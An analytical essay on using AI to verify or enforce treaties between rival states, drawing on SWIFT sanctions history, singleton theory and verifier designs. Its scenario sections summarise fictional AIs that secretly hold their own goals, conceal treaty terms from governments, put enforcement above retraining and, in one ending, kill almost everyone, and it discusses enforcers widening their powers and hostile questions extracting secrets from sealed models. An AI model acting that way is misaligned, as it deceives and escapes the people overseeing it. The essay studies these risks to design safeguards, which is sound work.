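In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, the European Parliament asked governments to consider excluding Russia from SWIFT. Pro-Palestinian groups meanwhile wanted SWIFT to disconnect Israeli banks. SWIFT refused to act on its own in either case and said it would not disconnect anyone "as a result of political pressure", according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It “Has No Authority” To Unplug Russia Or Israel*.

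On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, EU governments decided for Swift that it would cut off some Russian banks. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) banned messaging services, from 12 March, to seven named Russian banks and to any company in Russia more than half owned by one of them. The law firm White & Case notes that the EU consulted Britain, the United States and Canada first. Two days before the ban began, Swift's *Ukraine and Russia Geopolitical Issues and Sanctions Customer FAQs* (2022) still described the network as "a neutral utility".

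The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, which handled Europe's payments for gas. It also restricted only the messaging service, not all business with the banks. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) explained that a disconnected bank could still make permitted payments if it confirmed them by paper, fax or email. In July 2025, the EU largely closed that route by forbidding its companies to do any business with the listed banks.

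| EU decision | Russian banks added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 7 | 7 |
| June 2022 | 3 | 10 |
| February 2025 | 13 | 23 |
| July 2025 | 22 | 45 |
| October 2025 | 5 | 50 |
| April 2026 | 20 | 70 |
| July 2026 | 33 | More than 100 |

The latest additions took effect on 13 August 2026, according to Noerr's *21st sanctions package* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026) reported that on 23 November the Commission proposed to extend the ban to about 60 more banks and remove them from SWIFT.

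All member states must agree to each of these packages, which can take time. The April 2026 package followed what Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called a "deadlock" (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). SWIFT has no vote, and once the governments agree, the law requires it to disconnect the banks.

### Watching the traffic and blocking it

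*Weaponized Interdependence* offers a general explanation of these events. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most traffic passes. New users prefer to connect to the service that already has the most users, so the largest hub keeps growing. Many scholars had instead expected global networks to spread power among states, because states that depend on each other would all suffer if one of them disrupted trade.

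A state with power over a hub can read the traffic to learn about its adversaries, as the United States did with SWIFT's records. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate. The state can also cut its adversaries off, as when Iranian and Russian banks were banned from SWIFT, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

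Under the theory, the state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that position. The internet shows why the laws and agencies matter. A large share of the world's online traffic ran through American companies, and the National Security Agency collected data from them on a vast scale. But the United States mostly did not order those companies to cut other countries off, because it lacked the legal tools and thought an open internet served its interests.

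Farrell and Newman present their two cases, SWIFT and the internet, as a test of whether the theory is plausible, not as proof. The theory also doesn't apply to markets without a central hub, such as the world oil market, which has too many buyers and sellers for any single hub to control.

The 2018 suspension suggests that jurisdiction has to include more than the power to give direct orders. SWIFT was a Belgian company, and European governments opposed the suspension. But the United States could threaten to penalize SWIFT, and many of the banks that own it need access to dollars. Farrell and Newman had thought that Washington might struggle to act alone against united European opposition, but in this case it had little difficulty.

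### How much damage did the cut-offs do?

It is hard to measure how much losing SWIFT access harms a country, because governments have usually imposed other sanctions at the same time. In 2012, the EU also banned imports of Iranian oil. The Russian banks on the March 2022 list were all already under European or allied sanctions, according to the regulation. Researchers cannot compare them with similar banks that lost only SWIFT access, because there were none.

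The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that EU exports to Russia were 66 percent lower in 2025 than in 2021, and imports 83 percent lower. These figures reflect trade bans at least as much as banking sanctions. The Commission says that sanctions have "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system", but it also forecasts that Russia's economy will grow by 1.3 percent in 2026. The Commission would also have little reason to keep banning more banks if the earlier bans had stopped Russia's foreign payments.

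Iran's behaviour in the nuclear talks is better evidence that the cut-off hurt. According to Farrell and Newman, its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made lifting the SWIFT ban a top priority, and governments do not usually use their bargaining power to remove a minor nuisance.

### Ways around SWIFT

Farrell and Newman predicted that states would build alternatives if others used the hubs against them too often. Russia began developing its System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS) in 2014, when exclusion from SWIFT first became a serious possibility. In early 2024, Russia's central bank reported that about 550 institutions used it, including roughly 160 foreign ones.

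China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015. In 2024 it processed 8.2 million payments worth about 175 trillion yuan, 43 percent more by value than the year before. Unlike SWIFT, CIPS settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. Many of its users still send their instructions through SWIFT, which carried 6.5 billion messages in 2016, nearly 800 for every payment CIPS processed in 2024. One payment can require several messages, so the true gap is narrower, but still very wide.

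The EU also penalizes foreign banks for joining SPFS, the Russian system. In April 2026, it banned business with four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, either for helping Russia evade sanctions or for connecting to SPFS. In July it added a Kyrgyz bank connected to SPFS, according to *21st package of sanctions*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A small bank that wants European customers now has a strong reason to stay off SPFS. The April package also removed five foreign institutions from the list after they promised to stop the conduct that had put them there.

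In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up their own channel, a company called INSTEX, to support trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. So the prediction has come only partly true. States that fear exclusion have invested in alternatives, but the American allies who could most easily build a rival hub have not built one.

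### Where to put the AI

SWIFT became a sanctions tool because governments with some legal leverage over the company used that leverage for their own purposes. SWIFT itself turned down requests in 1992 and 2014, and it usually disconnected banks only when European law required it. The leverage came from a copy of its records in Virginia in 2001, from its incorporation in Belgium in 2012 and 2022, and probably from the threat of American penalties in 2018.

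A and B should therefore ask which governments could give orders to the people who keep their AI running. If they host it in a neutral country, C, then C's courts could demand the AI's records, and C's parliament could order the operator to stop serving B. C's neutrality today would be only a weak guarantee against such orders. SWIFT's founders chose Belgium twenty years before the European Union existed, and they could hardly have foreseen that it would one day decide which banks could use their network.

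A treaty could give the AI's operator immunity from C's courts, much as Austria gives the IAEA immunity in Vienna. SWIFT, an ordinary company, had no such protection. Immunity would make it harder for C to interfere lawfully, but it would not bind the country where the AI's chips are made.

If A's companies made those chips, A could refuse to replace them when they failed. In 2018, the United States barred its companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and Farrell and Newman think this led China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers. A and B could protect themselves by stockpiling spares. If the AI ran on 1,000 chips and 5 percent failed each year, 250 spares would last about five years, which might be long enough to find another supplier.

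Updates are a more serious weakness, because B would notice a missing chip but might not notice a small change in the software. A's government could secretly order the supplier to alter the AI's reporting rule or copy B's records. The US Treasury's use of SWIFT's records stayed secret for more than four years. A and B could agree that both must inspect and sign every update, though B could then hold up an urgent security fix. They should also make sure the AI can run without contacting its supplier, because if its licence expired every 90 days, whoever renewed it could switch the AI off.

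SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia as a sensible precaution against a breakdown in Europe, but this put them within reach of an American subpoena. If A and B each kept a full copy of the AI and its records, neither could easily cut the other off, but each would have the other's secrets on its own soil. Requiring a key from each state to unlock the copies would help protect those secrets, but as with the sealed record of findings, either state could then block use of the copies by withholding its key.

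### Where the comparison fails

B would have more leverage over an AI verifier than Iran had over SWIFT. Iran's banks were a tiny part of SWIFT, which could run without them. The AI would serve only two states at first, and it could not do its job without access to B's data centres. If A used its power over a supplier to stop B receiving the AI's findings, B could close its sites to the AI, and A would lose the findings about B.

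SWIFT also makes no judgements about the messages it carries, whereas the AI would decide whether a training run broke the treaty. SWIFT's history therefore provides good evidence about what governments do with a hub, but very little about whether an AI would expand its own role through its rulings.

Finally, the governments that imposed the bans of 2012 and 2022 were allies acting against a third country. A and B are rivals, and as long as they are the only members, neither can easily get the other's help in using the AI as a weapon. That could change if the arrangement succeeded and thirty other countries joined. A and B might then agree to use the AI against one of the new members, which would have no more say over it than Iran had over SWIFT.

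## Would deals enforced by AI lead to a single global authority?

SWIFT could do little more than refuse to carry a bank's messages, but an AI that controlled weapons, or the chips that both sides' economies ran on, could force a government to keep its promises. Some people who study AI expect rivals to want such an enforcer and to give it more and more to enforce, eventually creating a single global authority without conquest.

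The usual name for this outcome is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would be a singleton, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship. So would a machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as a ban on war, and otherwise left people alone. The definition depends on how much the agency could do, even if it seldom uses that power. An AI that only checks A and B's training cap is far from being a singleton, because either state can shut it out of its data centres.

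### From two rivals to one authority

The argument starts with the cost of rivalry. Suppose rival states A and B each have an income of 100 a year. If both spend 10 on arms, each has 90 left. If both disarm, each keeps 100. But if only A arms, it spends 10 and takes 40 from B, leaving A with 130 and B with 60. Each state therefore does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with 90.

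The next step in the argument is that only a lack of trust and enforcement keeps rival states from the better deal, which extends Fearon's account of war to peacetime rivalry. Unequal strength need not prevent a deal. If A could win most of what they dispute by competing, a deal can give A most of it and still save both sides the resources they would have used to compete. Even states with completely opposed goals could agree to a lottery weighted by their strength, unless they valued hurting each other for its own sake.

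AI could detect cheating and carry out an agreed penalty, which in this example must be more than 30 if detection is certain. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that states with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems military power to enforce it. The paper calls this idea speculative and assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

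An enforcer that can punish a state against its will has to be stronger than that state. Once it has handled one deal well, the rival states have a reason to bring it others, because they must still arm themselves over any dispute they leave out. They could stop arming for good if they could settle all their disputes permanently. By then the enforcer would hold all the weapons that mattered, and nobody could take them back.

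A single authority could also form without any agreement, if one state or company used AI to outgrow all the others. People who accept both arguments expect a single authority whether or not the deals work. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because of a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international bodies. But the trend has sometimes reversed. The UN grew from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 today, mostly because empires broke up.

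### Consensus-1, a fictional enforcer

The most detailed accounts of such an enforcer are fictional. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In both, the United States and China put an AI called Consensus-1 in charge of enforcing peace.

In the happier ending, the leading American AI in July 2028 is Safer-4, which is loyal to the people who run it. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, secretly has goals of its own. The two AIs negotiate a public peace treaty and a private bargain that divides the resources of space between them. They design Consensus-1 to enforce both, and to put that task above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Factories switch to chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs, and the two countries replace their old chips at about the same pace. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells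 Beijing only about the public treaty.

The replacement makes cheating steadily less attractive. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing infrastructure, and 30 on each side already run Consensus-1. A country that broke the treaty would have at most 70 units on its side against 130, made up of the 30 Consensus-1 units at home and all 100 of its rival's. Before the replacement began, it would have had 100 against 100. The two countries do not have to find every hidden chip, because Consensus-1 is strong enough to uphold the treaty once most chips run it.

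In the darker ending, both countries' AIs secretly have their own goals. In 2029, they propose Consensus-1 as a successor that will care about both peoples, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals and kills almost everyone in 2030.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's group, uses Consensus-1 again, but this time it has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The new chips take nearly a year to make, so governments begin by shutting down roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for AI. The scenario's author compares the arrangement to people accepting a government so that their neighbours cannot rob them. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both and was unsure whether this reflected the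 real world or a lack of imagination. Because the author took the idea from *AI 2027*, this scenario adds little evidence that the real world would go the same way.

The stories do show how an enforcer could take hold gradually, and how much power its designers would have. In all three versions, the AIs write the terms and at least one government does not know what it has agreed to.

### Would the enforcer be ready in time?

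Rivals would most want an AI enforcer when power is shifting quickly, which is when the commitment problem is worst. In the two-period example near the start, B attacked because it expected 1.3 from war and at most 1.1 from waiting. An enforcer that made A leave B 0.4 tomorrow, instead of 0.1, would have prevented the attack.

But A and B have to build the enforcer first. Let s be the probability that it is working before A becomes stronger. If A gives B the whole prize today, B can expect this much from waiting:

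1 + 0.4 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 1.1 + 0.3 × s

B will wait only if this is at least 1.3, which requires s to be at least two in three. A could make up for a less certain enforcer by promising more. If A promised B the whole prize tomorrow as well as today, s would need to be only two in nine. But A would then get nothing tomorrow if the enforcer was ready and 0.9 if it was late, so A would have a strong reason to delay the work. If s is below two in nine, B attacks whatever A promises.

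In the later scenario, the new chips take nearly a year to make, while the lead in AI passes from the United States to China and back within a few months. If real progress were nearly that fast, a state falling behind might well strike first. It might also attack the enforcer's data centres if it expected the finished system to lock in its weakness.

Higher stakes also give both sides more reason to negotiate, so fast change need not end in war. But Kokotajlo found the later scenario's quick treaty a bit too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing instead, or a world war might have broken out. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) similarly argues that an AI singleton could either free the world from war or trigger a catastrophic new one.

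### Would rivals trust it?

B would also have to believe, though not with certainty, that the enforcer was not secretly working for A. Suppose B values continued rivalry at 90, an honest enforcer at 100 and one that secretly serves A at zero. B should accept the enforcer if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 10 percent. If B feared that rivalry would end in war, and so valued it at only 50, it should accept any chance of betrayal below 50 percent. Frightened governments may therefore accept an enforcer that they would reject in calmer times. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, world leaders agree to Consensus-1 partly because they see few alternatives to war.

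*AGI and Lock-in* is fairly optimistic about checking what an AI is loyal to. An institution could test its systems in realistic simulations, reset them often to a tested state and examine their internal computations. But these methods mostly help one institution check its own AI. A and B would each have to worry that the other had planted a flaw the joint tests would miss.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have given an international authority control over all dangerous atomic activities, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It also distrusted a United Nations in which American allies had a majority. The plan failed, although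 both governments understood what atomic bombs could do. An AI might have eased Soviet worries about biased officials, but the two sides would still have disagreed about whether the ban or the controls should come first.

### How strong would the enforcer have to be?

An enforcer can be weaker than the state it punishes if the other state helps. Suppose state A has 50 units of military force and state B has 40. An enforcer acting alone would need more than 50 units to defeat A, but with B fighting alongside it, it would need only more than 10. An enforcer with 15 units could therefore uphold the deal against either state with the other's help. The two states could still dismiss it, because it could not resist their combined 90 units.

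If a is the stronger state's force, b the weaker state's and e the enforcer's, the enforcer can protect either state but cannot defy both when:

a − b < e < a + b

Disarmament can push the enforcer out of this range even if it never gains a weapon. If A and B keep cutting until they have 5 and 4 units, the upper limit falls to 9. The enforcer still has 15 units, so it can now defy them both. It has gone from broker to ruler because the states relied on it to keep them safe.

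A and B could prevent this by making the enforcer disarm along with them. Once they were down to 5 and 4 units, an enforcer with 2 would be strong enough to protect either from the other. Real military strength is harder to measure, since surprise or a new weapon can matter more than numbers. But the treaty should still compare the enforcer's strength with the two states' combined strength at every stage of disarmament. It should also count the enforcer's power over chips. An AI that could switch off both countries' data centres might not need weapons, and reducing the armies would not reduce this power.

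### Enforcement without an enforcer

The two states may not need an enforcer if each can punish the other. In the example with incomes of 100, a state that arms alone gains 30 in the first year. Its rival then arms too, and both lose 10 a year from then on. Let δ be the value a state puts on next year's income as a fraction of this year's. Keeping the deal is at least as good as breaking it if:

10 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 30

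This holds when δ is 0.75 or more. A government that cares moderately about the future will therefore keep its promise without a third party to enforce it, as long as the other side can see what it is doing, and a verifier would be enough to provide that.

Retaliation stops working if a single year of cheating could give one state a lead that its rival could never close, because the rival would then have no way to punish it. The case for a powerful enforcer therefore depends heavily on whether a state could gain a decisive advantage by cheating before anyone noticed. That is unlikely in most disputes between states, but it could happen in disputes over advanced AI itself.

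States could also spread enforcement among themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state's own AI agents refuse to break the treaty. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later recommendation from the *AI 2027* team, has the United States and China agree to prevent runaway AI progress and delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the deal would also include every other country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, with no single global regulator.

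The plan relies on an estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared projects. The team puts the chance of something like this plan happening at only 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a call for a "verified slowdown" that would likewise involve several companies in several countries.

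Spreading enforcement might not prevent a singleton as Bostrom defines it. His definition includes a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers favour each other, provided that the code effectively coordinates the whole world. A and B would probably still find this less dangerous than Consensus-1, since no one could seize control of the code by breaking into one system. But a code that everybody enforces on everybody else could be hard to reform, because no one would have the authority to grant an exception.

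### Would small deals keep growing?

Rivals who agree on their current strength may still be unable to make a permanent deal if they expect different futures. Suppose states A and B dispute resources worth 1, and both accept that A is now strong enough to hold 0.55. A thinks it will soon be strong enough to hold 0.7, while B thinks they will soon be equal, with 0.5 each. If each would lose 0.05 through continued rivalry, A will accept no less than 0.65 in a permanent deal and B no less than 0.45. These add up to 1.1, so no permanent deal is possible. A short-term deal is easy because, for now, A would accept 0.5 and B would accept 0.4, which add up to only 0.9. A trusted AI forecaster could narrow the disagreement, but A has little reason to accept a forecast that permanently reduces its share.

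States may also want to leave some matters open. A government might agree never to build a certain weapon but refuse to let any treaty fix its borders, religion or form of government. *Plan A* aims to keep its arrangements reversible. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that states could start with an arrangement meant to last a few decades and make it more durable as they became surer of what they wanted. That would make it easier for states to begin, but there might be no identifiable point at which the arrangement became permanent.

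The history of nuclear arms control suggests that agreements can expand without producing an enforcer, and can later shrink. The United States and the Soviet Union went from freezing their numbers of long-range missile launchers in 1972 to agreeing on deep cuts in 1991, without ever giving an outside body the power to enforce these limits. The United States later left two major treaties, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. AI diplomacy has made less progress so far. Before the September dialogue between the United States and China, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, advised against expecting it to produce an AI treaty.

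### Federations and alliances

States have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and the states often failed to pay. The Constitution of 1787 created a federal government that could levy its own taxes and raise its own army. The Swiss cantons turned their league into a federal state in 1848, after a short civil war.

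NATO's members, by contrast, have been allies since 1949 without merging. Each keeps its own forces and decides what help to send if another member is attacked. In 1952, six European countries signed a treaty to create a common army, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. The European Union now has a powerful court and a shared currency, but it still has no army.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that leaders accept a federation mainly to meet an outside military threat or to take advantage of an opportunity. The American states had reason to fear Britain and Spain. A global enforcer would have no outside enemy to unite its members, although a fear of losing control of AI might serve instead. NATO's members faced the Soviet Union for forty years and did not merge, so even a serious outside threat may not be enough. A and B are also each other's main threat,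 whereas the American states had just won a war together.

Given this history, a full merger looks much less likely than a set of partial deals. AI could make a merger more likely if it already ran both countries' armies, since handing enforcement to a joint system might then seem like a small step. The American case also shows how dangerous leaving a union can be. When southern states tried to secede in 1861, the question of whether they could was settled by a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

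### An enforcer that grows and one that never changes

An AI enforcer with discretion could widen its role as human institutions have, by interpreting its mandate more broadly or asking for more access. An enforcer that followed fixed rules perfectly would not do this, but it could preserve a bad settlement for a very long time.

*AGI and Lock-in* explains why such a settlement might outlast any government so far. Regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, rulers died, new technologies changed people's values or soldiers switched sides. A global AI enforcer would have no foreign rivals and no need for human soldiers. It would not age, and copies in many places could restore it after an accident. The paper argues that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.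 The paper calls this feasible but does not say it is likely. The argument also depends on engineers being able to give AI systems the intended aims and keep those aims from drifting, which the paper treats as less certain.

A permanent settlement would favour whoever held power when the parties made it. If A and B permanently divided the world's chips between themselves, a third country that later outgrew them both would still have none. The UN Security Council shows a mild version of this problem. Five countries have held permanent seats since 1945, and any of them can block a Charter amendment that would change this. India, now the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat. The Charter put a proposal for a general review conference on the General Assembly's 1955 agenda, but the members have never held one.

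Bostrom adds that a world of many states can limit failure in ways a singleton can't. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration or learn from more successful countries. If a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilization. But he warns against assuming that every singleton would try to expand its powers as large human bureaucracies do.

Which danger A and B face depends partly on how they word the enforcer's task. If they told the AI to halt any registered data centre whose meters show a run of more than 10^26 operations, it would have little room to expand its role. But the cap would become outdated as training methods improved, and the AI would not adjust it.

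Alternatively, the founders could tell the AI to make sure that nobody anywhere exceeds the cap. As chips became cheaper and spread to more buildings, an AI that followed this instruction faithfully would have to watch more and more places, so its powers would keep growing even though its goal stayed the same. Perfect loyalty therefore prevents mission creep only if the founders prescribe specific actions rather than an outcome.

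### Which safeguards suit which enforcer?

The two dangers call for different protections:

| | An enforcer with discretion | An enforcer with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | It takes on powers that nobody meant to give it | It keeps enforcing terms that have become harmful |
| Warning sign | New interpretations and wider inspections | Repeated failure to amend terms that few people still defend |
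| Useful safeguards | Both governments must approve new interpretations, and human judges hear appeals | Terms expire unless the parties renew them, and the parties agree in advance how to change them |

A safeguard against one danger can make the other worse. If both states must approve new interpretations, for example, either can block a sensible update. An amendment procedure makes the rules more flexible, but someone has to decide whether an amendment is valid, and if the AI does, it gains discretion.

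Expiry dates limit how long the AI can keep a power it has taken on and how long a bad rule can stay in force, because each ends with the term unless both states renew it. The history of the UN's review conference suggests that the treaty should lapse automatically rather than only promise talks on reform, which are easy to postpone. But the commitment problem returns whenever a term ends. If A expects to be much stronger in five years, a five-year deal will end just when B needs it. So A and B would want each term to outlast any shift in power they could foresee, and different parts of the treaty to expire in different years.

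*AGI and Lock-in* suggests making an institution resistant to all changes except a few kinds that its founders endorse, such as those made by democratic voting. A and B could similarly design the enforcer to stop either of them from changing the terms by force or fraud, but to accept any change they made together. People whom neither government represents would have no say, so the two states should avoid using the enforcer to settle questions that aren't theirs to decide, such as who owns space. They should also keep enough combined force to remove the enforcer if it ignored a joint order.

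## Can a verifier be built so that it can only verify?

States A and B would avoid most of the dangers of an enforcer if their AI could only check the training cap and report the result. A treaty clause limiting it to this would be fairly weak protection, since people can reinterpret it. Building the limits into the equipment would be stronger, because the AI would have no means of doing more. Nuclear arms control offers two models for this, which restrain the verifier in nearly opposite ways.

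### A light that turns green or red

Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a nuclear warhead need to know that a sealed container holds what the state has declared. They cannot look inside, because they might learn how to build a warhead. Instead, a machine called an information barrier measures the object inside, compares the result with a standard that both sides agreed on beforehand, and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed.

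In 2007, Britain and Norway started working together on a verifier that could only verify. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one from each country, built to a joint design. A detector picks up gamma radiation from a container, and an electronic unit compares it with the radiation that the declared material would give off. The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is missing or there is too little of it, then immediately deletes everything it measured. Because inspectors see only a coloured light, they have little reason to trust it unless they helped to design the machine.

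The first prototypes looked for radioactive cobalt in a mock weapon. A later version, tested on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio.

A machine like this cannot widen its own mandate, because it can answer only one question. But its narrowness can lead inspectors to ask for more access. In a 2010 exercise, the hosts refused to explain how their containers were built, so the inspectors could not rule out that someone might fool the detector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still listed interpreting results from an unknown object outside a laboratory as an unsolved challenge.

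### Data without a verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 took the other approach. It has never entered into force, but the organization preparing for it already runs a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves, underwater sound and radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna works out where and when each event happened and how strong it was, and screens out events that look natural, such as very deep earthquakes. Member states receive the analysis and the raw data, and they judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, the data centre supplied the location and magnitude of a seismic event, and governments called it a nuclear test.

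The treaty even lets a state give the data centre its own screening criteria, which the centre must apply for that state free of charge. A similar rule would let B set its own cut-off for suspicion, so nobody could manipulate B by changing a shared cut-off. The centre still has some influence, because a small country with few seismologists will probably look mainly at the events the standard screening doesn't remove.

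A and B could not copy this system completely, because training records are secret, unlike the tremors from an explosion. The data centre can leave the judgment to governments only because it shows them everything. An information barrier protects secrets by making the judgment for them, which causes little trouble when it is checking the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. The AI would have to protect secrets in the same way while answering much harder questions.

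### An AI without a memory

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, proposed a sealed system for questions too messy for a fixed formula. They call it a Trusted Capable Model Environment. In their simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing what they own, and an AI model acts as the third party they both trust. For the training cap, it would work like this:

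1. A and B choose a model and freeze it.
2. They agree on the exact prompt, such as "Answer 'not compliant' only if these logs show a training run of more than 10^26 operations".
3. They restrict the input to chip logs in a fixed format. The model has no other source of information.
4. They restrict the output to two permitted answers, and a filter blocks anything else.
5. A supplies its logs, the model answers, and the system erases everything before the next question.

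Both states must also be able to confirm that the system is running the agreed model and prompt. Shumailov and colleagues imagine X-raying the chips to compare them with their blueprints, shielding them from the outside world, and cutting the power between questions to erase the memory. Erasing it keeps A's secrets from leaking later and A's past conduct from counting against A in later answers.

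A regulator could use the same arrangement to check whether a company stores customers' data safely. The model reads the company's code and can answer only yes or no.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can so far achieve these properties only partly, and that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Human language is imprecise, so nobody can prove that a model has correctly answered a question written in it. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, on the simple task of checking whether any two connected points in a diagram had the same colour. It was right only 35 percent of the time, but it wrote a correct program to do the checking more often than that. Models have improved a lot since then, but the second finding is still useful to A and B because they can read a program before they trust it.

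A footnote in the proposal suggests that the trusted party might sometimes get limited authority to decide which queries to run. A and B would be making a mistake if they granted it, because an AI that chose its own queries would control its own inspections, even if it could answer only "compliant" or "not compliant".

### What a working version leaked

Duddu and He (2026) built and measured such a system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran three small open models on secure chips, which keep their contents encrypted and can sign a statement about which software they are running. In one test, one party supplied a document with sensitive details and others asked questions about it.

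The secure chips alone did not protect the secrets, because the models revealed them in their answers. Hostile questions drew out sensitive details, directly or in paraphrase, 59 to 100 percent of the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second AI that checked every answer and rewrote any that revealed too much. Leakage fell to between 1 and 3 percent.

These defences had fairly modest drawbacks. The models' scores on the document questions fell by less than two points out of 100, and their scores on general tests fell by up to about five. But on the task of finding what several private lists had in common, one model's score dropped from 78 to 64. Answering took two or three seconds, checking the answer took almost nine more, and rewriting it took a further 29.

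Duddu and He describe the measured leakage as a lower bound, because they counted only the sensitive details that their detection software recognized. They also left out leaks through the hardware itself. At 1,000 questions a week, even a 1 percent leak rate would mean ten leaks. A and B could reduce leakage considerably if the treaty fixed the questions and permitted only two possible answers, since each answer would then reveal very little.

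The two states would still have to trust whoever made the chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers today's secure chips probably good enough for checking commercial models, but notes that they were not designed with attacks by great powers in mind. According to Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, anyone with access to the manufacturer's keys could in principle forge a chip's statement about its software. If A's companies made the chips, B would be relying on those companies to certify that A was honest.

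### A design for states that distrust each other's chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to do without any chip that both states must trust. The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash. If B were inspecting A, the system would work as follows:

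1. Simple devices on the network cables in A's data centre copy the traffic and turn it into hashes. Only the hashes leave the building, and A keeps the data.
2. A computes the same hashes itself, to make sure that B's devices are sending nothing else.
3. B later picks some of the hashes at random and challenges A to account for them.
4. A feeds the matching data into a sealed audit room inside its own data centre. If A cannot produce data that fits the hash, it fails the check.
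5. At least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, repeat the original computation and check it against the treaty.
6. If the computers agree, the room releases a minimal answer. When nothing is wrong, this can be just the list of hashes that B asked about.

State A cannot rewrite its records once state B has their hashes, and it does not know in advance which records B will pick. The only components both states need to trust are very simple, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light, and either side can examine these under a microscope.

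Cankaya presents the design as a draft and invites experts to find its faults. Some of its parts do not exist yet. It also works better for checking how companies use a finished model than for checking training, which moves far more data between chips. This is a serious gap for a treaty about training. To cover training, the devices would have to sit around a whole cluster of chips or on much faster internal cables, and it is unclear how practical that would be.

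A failed check might also come from a faulty chip or a software error. If A could blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks would deter very little, but if B treated every fault as cheating, the treaty would soon collapse. A and B would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

### How many checks are enough?

B can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a fraction p of A's computing work breaks the treaty and B checks n random pieces of it. Each piece is innocent with probability 1 − p, so the chance that B catches at least one violation is:

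1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3,000 checks and a violation rate of 0.1 percent, this is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent.

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If all 3,000 checks come back clean, B knows it had at least a 95 percent chance of finding a violation if the violation rate was 0.1 percent or more. That is not the probability that A is honest, which also depends on what B believed before checking.

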